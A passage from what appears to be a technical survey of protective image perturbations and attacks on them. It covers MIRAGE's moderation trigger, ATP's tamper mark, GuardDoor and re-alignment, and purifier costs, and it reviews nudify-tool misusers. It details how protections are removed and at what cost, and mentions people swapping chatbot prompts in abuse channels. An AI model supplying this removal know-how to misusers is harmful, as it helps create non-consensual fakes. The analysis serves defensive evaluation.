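| JPEG compression, slight blurring or halving the size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 90% | 77% | 85% |
| Square crop with more contrast and sharpening | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Cleaning with an open-weight editor | 56% | 65% | 78% |
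| Reversing the perturbation with public encoders | 8% | 11% | 6% |

MIRAGE held up well against processing that a website or casual user might apply. It did worse against the method of Pleimling and colleagues, in which the attacker first has a general image model clean the photo. Some of the resulting edits were too distorted to count as successes, but Gemini still produced a usable edit for about 35% of the photos. An attacker who tried all three services would succeed at least that often.

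The last row shows an adaptive attacker who runs MIRAGE's optimisation in reverse to move the photo's embedding away from explicit content. This worked with only four public encoders and less than half as many steps as the defender used. It also damaged the photos. The AI judge rated many of GPT-Image's edits as no longer showing the same person, but most of Gemini's and Grok's edits were usable.

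An attacker can also edit the photo on their own computer, where there is no filter. Nasery and colleagues combined MIRAGE with a PhotoGuard-style perturbation designed against a FLUX.2 editor. The combination blocked edits on the hosted services and spoiled the local ones. Their evidence is a few example pictures, and the photo's owner has to guess which local editor the attacker will use.

### False refusals and changes to the filter

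MIRAGE also blocks people who have permission to edit the photo. The owner can avoid this by keeping an uncloaked original, but a friend or a newspaper with only the published copy can't. MIRAGE pushes the photo towards explicit content in several public models at once, so a social network's filter could also flag it and delete the post or lock the account. A false alarm could be especially serious for a photo of a child. The tests covered only image editors, so it is unclear how often false alarms would happen.

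The number of wrongful refusals a provider would have to deal with depends on how many people use such tools. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models. If protected photos caused one wrongful refusal for every 10,000 of those images, there would be more than 300,000 wrongful refusals a week.

Nasery and colleagues expect providers to accept some false refusals, because letting harmful content through can lead to lawsuits and damage their reputation. That is plausible while few people use MIRAGE, but users also complain when providers refuse too much. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that GPT-Image-2 rejects requests that ChatGPT accepts, even at the less restrictive moderation setting. If this one developer's experience is typical, the MIRAGE results may not apply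 to ordinary ChatGPT users, because the team ran its tests through the developer interfaces.

A provider could undo MIRAGE without changing its image generator. The simplest way is to make the filter less strict, and OpenAI's developer documentation already describes two levels of strictness for generated images. A provider could also judge the photo together with the instruction and allow harmless edits. OpenAI describes such a combined check for one of its Images 2.5 models, alongside a separate classifier for uploaded images.

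Retraining the filter would be more precise. The provider could run MIRAGE on its own pictures and train the filter to ignore the perturbation, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a face-recognition model to ignore cloaks. The filter could still catch real explicit material, but every MIRAGE photo already online would lose its protection.

Protection can also change when no one is trying to defeat it. Nasery and colleagues saw Grok's refusal rate change considerably between early and mid-June 2026, which they think may reflect unannounced updates. OpenAI has since released two newer versions of its image system, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. The June results don't show whether MIRAGE works on either version.

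### A mark that breaks when someone removes the protection

Unlike MIRAGE, Anti-Tamper Perturbation (ATP) depends on the provider's agreement. Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, designed ATP for online services that fine-tune a model on a customer's photos of a person. An attacker can still purify a protected photo, but ATP gives the provider a way to detect the purification.

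ATP makes two changes to a photo. It adds an ordinary protective perturbation, such as Anti-DreamBooth's, and an authorisation mark, which is a hidden 32-bit message that the provider can read. Most watermarks have to survive compression and resizing, but this one has to break. ATP combines the two changes as

x′ = F⁻¹[ M ⊙ A(F(x)) + (1 − M) ⊙ P(F(x)) ]

F converts each block of 16 × 16 pixels into wave strengths, much as JPEG does, and F⁻¹ converts them back into pixels. A adds the mark and P adds the perturbation. M is a random grid of ones and zeros that assigns about half of the wave strengths to the mark and the rest to the perturbation, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

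The perturbation and the mark change different waves, so the mark stays readable after the perturbation is added. But every pixel depends on all the waves in its block, so changing the pixels to remove the perturbation also damages the mark. The provider rejects a photo if more than 3 of the mark's 32 bits are wrong.

Li and colleagues tested ATP with four existing protections on photos of 100 people. After JPEG compression, resizing or GridPure, every request failed the provider's check and was rejected. In unpurified photos, fewer than one in 1,000 of the mark's bits was wrong, and the perturbation spoiled the generated faces about as much as it did without the mark. The check adds about 0.008% to fine-tuning time, according to the supplement to *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*.

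An attacker who knew both M and the block size could remove the perturbation and leave the mark intact, which reduced the protection rate to 33%. Knowing only one of the two was not enough in the tests. But an attacker who had M could try the few plausible block sizes in turn, so the scheme depends on the provider keeping M secret. M is far too large to guess, with 786,432 entries for a 512 × 512 colour photo.

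ATP would be harder to introduce than these results suggest. Thorough purification can leave about half of the mark's bits wrong, which is the same error rate expected from a photo that was never marked. To stop attackers, the provider therefore has to reject all unmarked photos, including nearly every photo from before the scheme began. To use their own photos, customers would need copies with the mark but without the perturbation. The provider would also have to check who owns a photo before marking it, because otherwise an attacker could purify a stolen portrait and request a new mark.

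### If one provider does not take part

An attacker can take the photo to a provider that doesn't check for ATP's mark, or fine-tune a model on their own computer. In either case, only the ordinary perturbation protects the photo, and the attacker can remove it without being detected. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning locally still discourages some people because it requires more computing power than using an online service.

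MIRAGE likewise doesn't protect a photo in an editor that has no moderation filter, or whose filter responds to different content. In both cases, the attacker can choose any editor that is good enough, so the photo is only as safe as it is in the least protective of them. A crude fake may not need the best editor, so even one provider that doesn't take part can greatly weaken the protection.

A provider can also offer a protection that covers very little. In 2026, the social network X introduced a setting for blocking Grok from editing uploaded photos, after a scandal in which people used Grok to create about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reports that the setting only stops others from tagging Grok in a reply to request an edit, and that there are many ways around it. Unless a law requires more, the provider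 decides how much its protection covers.

### GuardDoor's response inside the encoder

The provider of an open-weight model has to build any protective response into the model before releasing it, because the model then runs on other people's computers, where the provider can't inspect uploads. *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) does this by training the encoder to react to a hidden trigger. A photo's owner sends it to the provider and gets back a copy that contains the trigger.

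To add the trigger, the provider runs the photo once through an encoder and decoder, which leaves a faint pattern that depends on the picture. It takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for a PhotoGuard perturbation. The provider then trains the encoder to

minimise ‖D(E(x)) − x‖² + α · ‖E(h(x)) − E(x₀)‖²

where E is the encoder, D the unchanged decoder, h(x) the copy with the trigger and x₀ a black picture. The first term keeps the encoder working normally on other pictures, and α balances the two terms. The second makes the encoder represent a picture with the trigger as if it were black, so the editor has nothing useful to edit. PhotoGuard has a similar aim, but it has to mislead an encoder that nobody has trained to cooperate.

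Zeng and colleagues tested both protections on 400 faces and paintings with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows the PSNR between edits of the protected and unprotected pictures. A lower PSNR means the protection changed the edit more, which is better for the defender.

| Removal method | PhotoGuard | GuardDoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 10.2 |
| Random noise | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| AI upscaling | 20.2 | 11.7 |
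| DiffPure | 20.9 | 12.0 |
| JPEG compression | 20.7 | 13.5 |
| IMPRESS | 21.0 | 15.5 |

Even after IMPRESS, the most effective remover, GuardDoor disrupted edits more than PhotoGuard did with no removal. It did less well on faces from a collection it had not trained on, where IMPRESS raised the PSNR to 18.8 decibels. The test may also have favoured GuardDoor, because the upscaler and this version of DiffPure both belong to the Stable Diffusion family. They pass the photo through their own encoder and decoder, which might leave a pattern similar to the trigger. A purifier with a different design could be a harder test.

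The trigger in these experiments comes from the public encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so attackers could train a remover on it, as with LightShed. The trigger could also cause false refusals, because every picture that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates comes out of the same decoder and may contain a similar pattern. Someone who edited a picture and then tried to edit the result again might get a black image. GuardDoor only slightly changed how the encoder handled ordinary pictures, but that test used photos and paintings, not generated images.

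GuardDoor gives a photo little or no protection against a model whose provider doesn't take part, because that model hasn't been trained to respond to the trigger. ATP at least leaves an ordinary perturbation in the photo.

*Perturb a Model, Not an Image*, from 2025, also moves the protection into the model, but it aims to stop people from fine-tuning the model on particular individuals. This could protect a person's old uncloaked photos, which a new perturbation can't do. But the provider has to know in advance whom to protect.

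### Training the response away

In October 2026, Kang and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has the model's parameters can train away a response like GuardDoor's. They used Mist's perturbation as the trigger so that image owners could keep using an existing tool. In a step called protective alignment, the provider trains the encoder and part of the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn Mist-protected pictures into a high-contrast pattern.

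Like LightShed's developers, the attacker runs the public tool on unrelated pictures to get training pairs. The attacker then repeats the provider's training, but with the clean picture as the target instead of the pattern. Kang and colleagues call this a re-alignment attack.

To resist the attack, the provider can simulate it during training and correct the model whenever the protection starts to disappear. In simplified form, the provider solves

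minimise L_now(θ) + λ · L_after(ψ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ψ for the parameters after a simulated attack. L_now and L_after penalise the loss of protection or of ordinary image quality before and after that attack, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

A simulation of three to five steps covers only the beginning of a real attack. In long-horizon training, the provider also simulates a full pass through the training pictures once per round and records the resulting change, Δ, in the model's parameters, θ. The short simulations then start from θ + Δ, which is closer to the parameters a persistent attacker would reach.

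Kang and colleagues carried out the real attack with 73 Monet paintings and measured protection on 100 other artworks. The protection score is the LPIPS between edits of each artwork's protected and clean versions, and a higher score means stronger protection. Mist alone scored 0.225 on the original model, and the team considered the added protection gone once the score fell to that level. Clean-image fidelity is the PSNR between the new model's reconstructions of unprotected pictures and the original model's.

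| Provider's training | Protection before attack | Protection after 20 passes | Passes until removal | Clean-image fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective alignment only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 | 30.9 dB |
| With short-horizon training | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 | 29.8 dB |
| With long-horizon training | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 | 25.7 dB |

Without long-horizon training, a single pass through the 73 paintings removed the protection. The scores ended up well below 0.225, probably because the attack also taught the encoder to undo Mist's own effect. With long-horizon training, the score was still 0.714 after one pass. The attack also damaged the attacker's copy of the long-horizon-trained model, whose clean-image fidelity fell to 21.3 decibels by pass 20.

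This resistance lowers reconstruction quality for everyone who uses the model, including people who never edit a protected picture. The drop from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels means that the squared difference from the original model's output is about 3.3 times as large. Some of that difference is harmless. Measured against the pictures themselves, reconstruction quality fell from 27.2 decibels in the original model to 24.7.

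The size of the gain is uncertain. In a second run with the same settings, the score after 20 passes was 0.495 instead of 0.622, though it was still 0.424 after 50 passes. One of the 100 artworks was never protected. Small changes to the training also affected the protection. Without a penalty for reconstructions too close to the clean picture, fidelity was almost the same, at 26.0 decibels, but the attack removed the protection by pass 10.

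Kang and colleagues tested only Mist, at a perturbation limit of 2/255, and did not tune the attack to the defence. Their attacker retrained only the encoder, although the provider had also changed part of the decoder, and used a single learning rate. A determined attacker could vary all of this and use more than the test's 1,460 training examples (20 passes through 73 paintings), including more pictures. Under their score, any badly distorted edit also counts as protection. After pass 20, the long-horizon model produced shapeless texture instead of the intended pattern, which still prevents a good imitation but shows that the trained response had broken down.

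### The unmodified copies already in circulation

A more basic weakness of both GuardDoor and tamper-resistance training is that an attacker with an unmodified copy of the parts the provider changed can put them back, restoring the original model without any training. Kang and colleagues therefore assume that no such copy is available, which would be true if the provider had only ever released the protected version.

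That assumption is false for the model they used, because the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 is public. GuardDoor's experiments used the same model and changed only its encoder, so an attacker could replace the changed encoder with the public one.

The condition is also false for the other open-weight models that researchers used in the removal and editing tests, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1 and the FLUX.2 editors. People already have copies without a protective response, and the providers can't recall them. A new model would meet the condition only if its encoder and decoder were also new. If the developer reused an earlier model's encoder and decoder, as developers often do, attackers could take the unmodified parts from that model.

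Even if a completely new model were protected, attackers could keep using an older editor, so the protection would matter mainly for fakes that older editors can't make well enough. Attackers could also train a replacement on the protected model's outputs. Kang and colleagues leave this attack out of their tests because, in principle, no protection built into a model's parameters can withstand it.

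A response like GuardDoor's would be harder to remove from a hosted editor because the attacker can't retrain or replace the encoder. The attacker would have to purify the photo or use a different editor.

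## Estimating an attacker's compute and time

Most of the removal methods described so far run on a single graphics card (GPU), and some need only an account with a commercial image service. The attacker also has to set up the method, repeat it when it fails and, for some protections, wait until someone invents a method that works.

### What each method requires

Zhao and colleagues give the most complete figures. They measured running times on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. EditorClean took about four hours to train and then about one minute to clean each picture. GridPure and IMPRESS needed no training, but took 3 minutes and 12 minutes per picture, respectively.

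Zhao and colleagues also built VAE-Trans, a purifier that needs less compute. They fine-tuned a copy of the editor's encoder for about an hour to give noisy pictures nearly the same latents as clean ones. Cleaning a picture then takes one pass through this encoder and the original decoder. For PhotoGuard pictures edited with Stable Diffusion 1.5, VAE-Trans lowered FID from 69.9 to 33.7, about as much as EditorClean did. It was less effective on AdvDM pictures, lowering FID from 60.4 to 39.6, while EditorClean lowered it to 24.5. VAE-Trans also requires an encoder that the attacker can download and retrain.

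Attackers don't need to train general image models. Pleimling and colleagues list the graphics cards they used but not the time per picture. They report that all their GPT-4o editing cost about $73. It covered at least about 340 pictures, so each cost at most about 21 cents.

Kang and colleagues measured the length of their re-alignment attack, which retrains a model to ignore a protection, in passes through the attacker's paintings, not hours. Their figures for the provider's training allow a rough conversion. That training took about 35 hours on an RTX 5090, a newer consumer card, for 80 passes through 3,602 pictures, or 0.44 seconds per picture per pass. At that speed, one pass through the attacker's 73 paintings would take about half a minute.

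| Method | Hardware | Set-up | Per picture | Skill and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy upscaling | Enough to run an AI upscaler | None | Adding noise and running the upscaler once | Low; ready-made tools |
| LightShed | Enough to train an autoencoder | Training on the protection tool's output | One run of the autoencoder | High without the trained model; needs the protection tool |
| General image models | A100, A40, Quadro RTX 8000 and Titan RTX cards; no card needed for GPT-4o | None | Time not reported; at most about 21 cents with GPT-4o | Low; a downloaded model or a paid account |
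| EditorClean | One RTX 3090 | About 4 hours | About 1 minute | Moderate; fine-tuning a large open-weight model |
| Re-alignment | One consumer card | Time not reported; roughly half a minute per pass | No extra work | Moderate; needs the model's parameters and the protection tool |

The model with long-horizon training still resisted re-alignment after 20 passes, which would take an attacker an estimated 11 minutes. In a second run, it resisted for 50 passes, or about 27 minutes. Nobody has tested an overnight run. The provider, by comparison, spent about 71 hours on training, 35 to add the protective response and 36 to make it harder to remove.

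Attackers can skip the set-up work once someone shares a finished remover. Pleimling and colleagues have published their code, and Zhao and colleagues plan to release both of their purifiers. *Lightshed Artifact* (2025) contains LightShed's trained model, but its public record restricts the files to approved users, so other attackers would have to train their own. Once trained, the model can be reused. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes running LightShed on new pictures without retraining it or adjusting its thresholds.

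### Single targets and bulk scraping

If S is the cost of setting up a method, k the number of attempts per picture and c the cost of one attempt, then cleaning N pictures costs

C(N) = S + N × k × c

GPU rental prices vary by card and month, so the table below uses a rate of $1 an hour. At 50 cents an hour, the GPU figures would be half as large. The GPT-4o figures use the upper limit of 21 cents, based on the bill that Pleimling and colleagues reported in February 2026. Every row covers one attempt per picture and excludes the attacker's own working time.

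| Method | 1 picture | 20 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 1 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.21 | $4.20 | $210 | $210,000 |
| IMPRESS | $0.20 | $4.00 | $200 | $200,000 |
| GridPure | $0.05 | $1.00 | $50 | $50,000 |
| EditorClean | $4.02 | $4.33 | $21 | $16,700 |

Training EditorClean makes little sense for one portrait, because GPT-4o costs 21 cents and needs no preparation. The two cost about the same for about 20 pictures, which is roughly the number needed to copy an artist's style. For a million pictures, EditorClean costs less than a tenth as much as GPT-4o.

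Labor costs make a trained remover even less attractive for small jobs. If setting up EditorClean takes a skilled person three hours at $50 an hour, S rises by $150, and EditorClean becomes cheaper than GPT-4o only after about 800 pictures. Someone harassing one person or imitating one artist will usually do better with a ready-made model.

A company that scrapes a billion pictures can ignore set-up costs, but one minute per picture is too slow. At that speed, running EditorClean on the whole collection would take one GPU about 1,900 years and cost about $17 million. The company needs a fast check to find the protected pictures first. At an assumed 100 pictures a second, a trained detector would check the collection in about 2,800 GPU hours, for $2,800. If one picture in a thousand were protected, cleaning only those with EditorClean would cost another $17,000.

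LightShed is well suited to processing images in bulk because it estimates the perturbation once and uses the estimate for both detection and removal. Even if training it cost $10,000, that would add only a thousandth of a cent per picture across a billion pictures, though it would be far too much to spend on a single portrait.

### What protection costs the defender

PhotoGuard reportedly takes 19 minutes and 25 GB of graphics memory to protect one image. The RTX 3090, which can train and run EditorClean, has slightly too little memory to run this version of PhotoGuard. In their GuardDoor experiments, Zeng and colleagues measured only 12 seconds for a PhotoGuard perturbation. The two times probably come from different versions of PhotoGuard, since attacking the whole editing process takes far more computation than attacking the encoder.

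Protecting a family's 500 photos at 19 minutes each would take about 158 hours, or almost a week of continuous computing. An attacker with EditorClean could clean all of them in about 12 hours, including training. The attacker can also clean only the photos they want to use, while the family has to protect every photo that someone might misuse.

DiffVax, a 2024 protection against AI photo editing, removes most of the computation needed to protect each photo. It uses a network trained in advance to produce a suitable perturbation for any photo, so protecting a new one takes milliseconds. As with a trained remover, the heavy optimisation happens only once, however many photos the network protects.

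But a fast protection tool also reduces the time needed to make training data for a remover. Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned a model to remove UnGANable's cloaks using 5,000 pairs of protected and unprotected faces. Making that many pairs would occupy one GPU for 66 days if the tool took 19 minutes per picture, but only for minutes if it took milliseconds. Even so, a slow tool is not much of a barrier, since BridgePure needed only 5 to 10 pairs and EditorClean needed none.

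### How many tries the attacker needs

The cost formula leaves open how many attempts each picture takes. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, offer a way to calculate this. They studied whether developers can prevent misuse of an image generator by removing certain pictures from its training data. Nobody can test every possible way of misusing a model, so they require only that a given attacker can't succeed within a reasonable time:

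t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time the attacker needs to adapt the model, t₂ is the time to generate and check one picture, and t_max is how long the defence should hold. Q is the number of tries the attacker needs to succeed with probability α. For a protected photo, t₁ would be the time to set up a remover, and t₂ the time to clean the photo, edit it and check the result.

If each try succeeds with probability r and the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Q is therefore the smallest n for which

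1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

Suppose the attacker wants a 95% chance of success, each try takes 10 minutes, and no setup is needed. If 40% of tries succeed, five tries give a 92.2% chance of at least one success and six give 95.3%, so the attacker needs six tries, which take an hour. If only 1% succeed, the attacker needs 299 tries, which take about 50 hours. These success rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

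When r is small, Q is roughly 3/r at this α, so halving the chance of success per try doubles the number of tries needed. Creţu and colleagues mention 20 years as a possible t_max. If each try takes 10 minutes, a protection would last that long only if fewer than about one try in 350,000 succeeded.

The condition measures elapsed time, which an attacker can shorten by renting more cards. Ten cards would finish the 299 tries in about 5 hours instead of 50, still for about $50 at $1 an hour per card. A person also has to check the results, which adds only 50 minutes at ten seconds each. Anyone claiming that a protection lasts 50 hours therefore needs to specify how many cards the attacker has.

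### Why tries may not be independent

If one attempt to edit a photo fails, later attempts on the same photo tend to fail too, because the perturbation is the same each time. A new attempt may use different random noise, but if the perturbation has distorted the photo's latent, every attempt starts from a distorted latent.

In an extreme case, a remover might always work on 40% of photos and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 40% per try, as in the example above, but the attacker succeeds with only 40% of the photos however many tries they make, rather than 95% after six. An average over many photos can't show whether each photo has a 40% chance or whether some are easy and others impossible.

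The results for individual artworks in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* suggest that photos and artworks do differ in this way. Pleimling and colleagues gave GPT-4o the roughly 52 UnGANable faces on which Stable Diffusion 3 had failed. GPT-4o recovered about two of them, but would have recovered about 40 if its chance of success on each had been 78%, the same as Stable Diffusion 3's overall.

Switching methods can also help an attacker a lot. FLUX left the PRC watermark detectable in 25.8% of 500 pictures. Pleimling and colleagues then ran GPT-4o on the 100 of those pictures in which the watermark was strongest, and afterwards the detector found it in only one of them. Detection over the whole set fell to 6.0%. The number of tries an attacker needs therefore depends on whether the two methods fail on the same pictures, which can't be worked out from their separate success rates.

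Attackers also change methods when one keeps failing. Someone who has failed 20 times is unlikely to try the same method another 279 times. If they switch to a method with a 40% chance of success per attempt, they will probably succeed within six more attempts. The formula then greatly overestimates the work involved.

An attacker's attempts can also fail because a commercial service refuses the image. In another test by Pleimling and colleagues, GPT-4o's moderation system wrongly blocked 9 of 100 harmless watermarked pictures. Uploading a blocked picture again might produce another refusal.

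### Why a preference rate is not a success rate

In the user study by Hönig and colleagues, participants chose between imitations of protected and unprotected art. With noisy upscaling, they preferred the imitations of protected art about 40% of the time. Even a perfect remover would score only 50% on this measure, so the 40% is not a suitable value for r.

The rate could also be far above or below the attacker's real chance of success. If every imitation of the protected art were good enough to sell but slightly worse than the imitation it was compared with, the score would be close to zero even though every attempt had succeeded. If both imitations were useless, annotators might split their votes evenly, giving a score of 50%. The study also combines votes on different prompts, so it doesn't record repeated attempts at the same picture.

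To estimate r, researchers would have to define a usable result, make several attempts on each protected picture and count how many meet that standard. UnGANable's matching rate at least has a clear standard, because it uses a face-recognition model to check whether the face is still recognizable as the same person. But the rate measures the share of different faces that matched, so it has the same problem as the 40% average above. Scores such as PSNR, LPIPS and FID measure how much pictures differ, and turning them into a success rate requires a threshold based on what the attacker wants.

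### Adding the time spent waiting

An attacker who fails today can keep the picture until a better method appears. The protection lifetime is therefore

lifetime = min over a of (w_a + t₁,a + t₂,a × Q_a)

where a is any attack, w_a is the delay between the picture's publication and the day the attacker can get that attack, and the other terms are the set-up time and the time for all the tries. For an attack that is already available, w_a is zero.

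Suppose an existing remover needs 299 tries, or 50 hours, and a better one will appear in three months and need only an hour. The protection's lifetime is 50 hours, because the attacker has no reason to wait. If the existing remover could never work on this image, the lifetime would be three months and one hour. Making the future attack 50 times slower would add only about two days.

Computing time therefore matters most when a usable attack already exists, because the hours needed to run an attack hardly affect the total if the attacker must first wait months for it. The wait, w, also depends on who is attacking. For noisy upscaling against Glaze, w was zero for anyone who thought of the method at once and 15 months for someone who waited for the paper by Hönig and colleagues. For LightShed, access is restricted, so w is longer for someone who has to build their own version.

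Glaze 2.1 was a response to noisy upscaling, an attack described in a June 2024 paper. By September, only about three months after that paper, *GLEAN* had reported promising results with a remover trained on Glaze 2.1, though these results are weaker evidence than the user study of noisy upscaling.

These two intervals average nine months, but they are a very poor basis for a forecast. Even if new attacks arrived at random at a constant average rate, intervals of 15 and 3 months would be compatible with a true average anywhere from about three months to six years (95% confidence interval). The chance that a new protection would last a year without a published attack could therefore be from about 2% to 85%.

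The real uncertainty is larger because the rate is unlikely to be constant. Researchers concentrate on popular tools, so an obscure protection may go unbroken because nobody has tried to break it. They also publish only some of what they find, and a criminal who finds an attack has no reason to publish it. Attacks on different protections aren't independent, since one new general image model can weaken many protections at once.

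### The effect of falling costs

Better methods can reduce an attacker's costs even if hardware prices stay the same. Zhao and colleagues found that IMPRESS, from 2023, took 12 minutes per picture, while EditorClean, from 2026, took 1 minute on the same GPU and restored edits better. EditorClean first needs four hours of training, but for large numbers of pictures it is still almost twelve times faster overall. Cheaper GPUs would reduce the cost further.

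Falling costs make little difference to someone attacking a single picture. If EditorClean's running cost fell by 90%, the attacker would save one and a half cents. The effect is greater for jobs that are still expensive. Redrawing a billion pictures would cost $1.7 million instead of $17 million, and a company might then clean its whole collection without first detecting which pictures are protected. The 299 tries that cost $50 today would cost $5.

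Cheaper computing also helps defenders protect new images, because they can run longer optimisations and use larger surrogate models. But it makes older images more vulnerable, because their protection is fixed at publication, while an attacker with a saved copy can keep attacking it as computing gets cheaper.

Falling costs could shorten the other parts of the lifetime too. If AI agents took over setting up a remover, the $150 of skilled labour in the earlier example would shrink, and trained removers would become practical for smaller jobs. If agents also found new attacks, the delay w would fall. However, the price of computing doesn't directly predict w, because noisy upscaling was affordable for 15 months before anyone published it.

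### Does Nightshade make unlicensed training more expensive?

Nightshade's developers say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until licensing becomes an attractive alternative. Whether the tool raises costs enough depends on how much a company must spend to avoid the poisoned pictures and what happens if it trains on them.

A company that doesn't check its pictures before training takes a risk. Shan and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 70% to 80% with 50 poisoned pictures of a concept, and more than 84% with 200. If the company noticed the damage only after training, it might have to find the poisoned pictures and retrain part of the model, which could cost far more than checking the pictures beforehand.

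At the assumed speed of 100 pictures a second, checking a billion pictures for Nightshade would cost about $2,800, plus the cost of training the detector. Licensing the same pictures would cost $10 million even at one cent each. On these figures, Nightshade closes less than a thousandth of the gap between the cost of scraping and the cost of licensing.

The company also loses the pictures it discards. As long as few artists use Nightshade, the company can easily replace those pictures with other scraped ones. The loss would matter more if most artists in a genre protected their work, if the company needed a particular artist's pictures, or if the detector wrongly flagged many unprotected pictures, such as grainy photos.

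Nightshade's developers could raise the cost again by releasing a version that existing detectors miss. The company would then have to train a new detector, and poisoned pictures it collected in the meantime might enter its model. But the company could generate training examples with the new version as soon as it was released. Even ten new detectors a year at $10,000 each would cost $100,000, or 1% of the $10 million for licences.

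Nightshade may be a greater threat to smaller developers, because they would spread the cost of a detector over fewer images and can't freely download LightShed's trained model. But they are also less likely to train a base model from scratch, which is the kind of training Nightshade is meant to disrupt.

If a company has a good detector, artists have to do most of the extra computing. At the detection rate that Foerster and colleagues reported, artists would need to make about 250,000 poisoned pictures of a concept to get 50 past LightShed. If each picture took ten minutes to protect, a single machine would need nearly five years to protect them all.

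## What a defender can assume and when temporary protection is worth having

Removing a perturbation often costs less than a dollar per picture. The protection still works against anyone who doesn't try to remove it, so its value depends partly on how real misusers behave, which laboratory tests don't measure.

### What real misusers do

Most of what researchers know about people who misuse images with AI concerns sexual fakes. "Nudify" apps generate a nude version of a photo of a clothed person (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that do this, which together have more than 40 million visitors a month. Most of these services offer some free use, and prices start at about $1 per image.

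Customers need almost no skill. Researchers who studied 20 of these sites in 2024 wrote in a USENIX article that making a convincing fake used to take expertise, but the sites now provide the whole infrastructure. The operator therefore decides how to process an upload. If protected photos became common enough to cause complaints, an operator could add a purifier once and every customer would benefit. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that a smaller number of connected groups often run the sites, so one group's purifier could quickly reach many of them. Operators have little reason to add one while few people protect their photos.

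People who misuse images also tell each other what works. The campaign group AI Forensics analysed nearly 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels where people share intimate images without consent. According to The Decoder, nudify bots were among the most sought-after services, and members swapped prompts for commercial chatbots such as Grok and Gemini. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* explains that a bot's audience, payment system and image generator are often kept elsewhere, so the operator can start again after the bot is removed. Someone whose first tool fails on a protected photo can probably find another easily.

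Whether someone keeps trying after a bad result may depend on why they want the fake. In a focus group described in Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*, young people mentioned jokes, revenge, blackmail and bullying. Someone making a joke may give up after one bad result, but a blackmailer has a reason to keep trying. The same article reports that a company behind three popular nudify services, which had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, blocked Australian users after a warning from the country's online safety regulator. The regulator expects fewer schoolchildren to become victims, which assumes that many of those users won't switch to another service.

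There is less evidence about people who copy artists. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, the illustrator Mignon Zakuga describes several would-be clients who left her waiting list and used AI images instead, often in a style like hers. According to Glaze's website, artists find poor imitations of their work online, often with the artist's name from the prompt still in the file's metadata. People who leave the name in are probably making little effort, and may never have heard of noisy upscaling. But careful forgers are harder to notice, so the imitations that artists find may not be typical.

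Nobody appears to have measured how often misusers encounter protected images, or how many of them then try to remove the protection. The closest thing to direct evidence is the Fawkes developers' suspicion in 2021 that a company, Microsoft, had trained its Azure service against their cloak.

### Four kinds of attacker

With so little evidence about how attackers behave, an owner should lean towards assuming that the attacker is capable. An owner who wrongly assumes that an attacker kept no copy of a photo may lose the protection they were counting on, while the opposite mistake only makes them more careful than they needed to be.

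In the table, "experiment" means researchers have shown what an attacker with this ability can do to at least some protections. "Judgement" means the entry is a guess about how people behave. The bulk scraper collects pictures for a searchable archive or for a dataset that others will use.

| | Casual user of a hosted editor | Person targeting one victim or artist | Bulk scraper | Company training models |
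|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the tool | None (judgement) | Doesn't need any (experiment) | Can detect common tools (experiment) | Can detect tools and train against them (experiment) |
| Stored copies | Has one file and may not keep it (judgement) | Keeps copies and may have unprotected ones (judgement) | Keeps everything (judgement) | Keeps its training collection (judgement) |
| Methods tried | One or two apps (judgement) | Several, keeping the best result (judgement) | One that is cheap enough for every picture (judgement) | Several, compared on clean pictures (judgement) |
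| Later models | Gets them when the service updates (judgement) | Can download or rent them (experiment) | Can run the archive through them (experiment) | Builds its own (judgement) |
| Patience | Minutes (judgement) | Days to years (judgement) | Years, at little cost (judgement) | Until the next training run or later (judgement) |

A defender can reasonably expect little effort from **a casual user**, but not every perturbation will stop one. PhotoGuard and similar protections had very little effect on commercial editors even when nobody tried to remove them, whereas MIRAGE usually worked. An owner worried about casual users therefore needs a protection that has worked on the editors those people use.

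**A person with a particular target** is harder to stop because they need only a few pictures and can keep trying. Hönig and colleagues expect that people who copy artists may try several tools, since most of them already ignore artists' requests not to use their work. This argument about motive is plausible, but it doesn't show how many of them have the time or interest to do so. An ex-partner or classmate may also have private photos that no tool protected.

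The owner can assume that **a bulk scraper** won't spend a minute of computing on cleaning each picture, because a billion pictures would take too much computing. But the scraper can still cause trouble by storing the pictures and passing them on to someone who will clean them. It can also pick out protected pictures with little computing, as the detectors for face cloaks and Nightshade showed.

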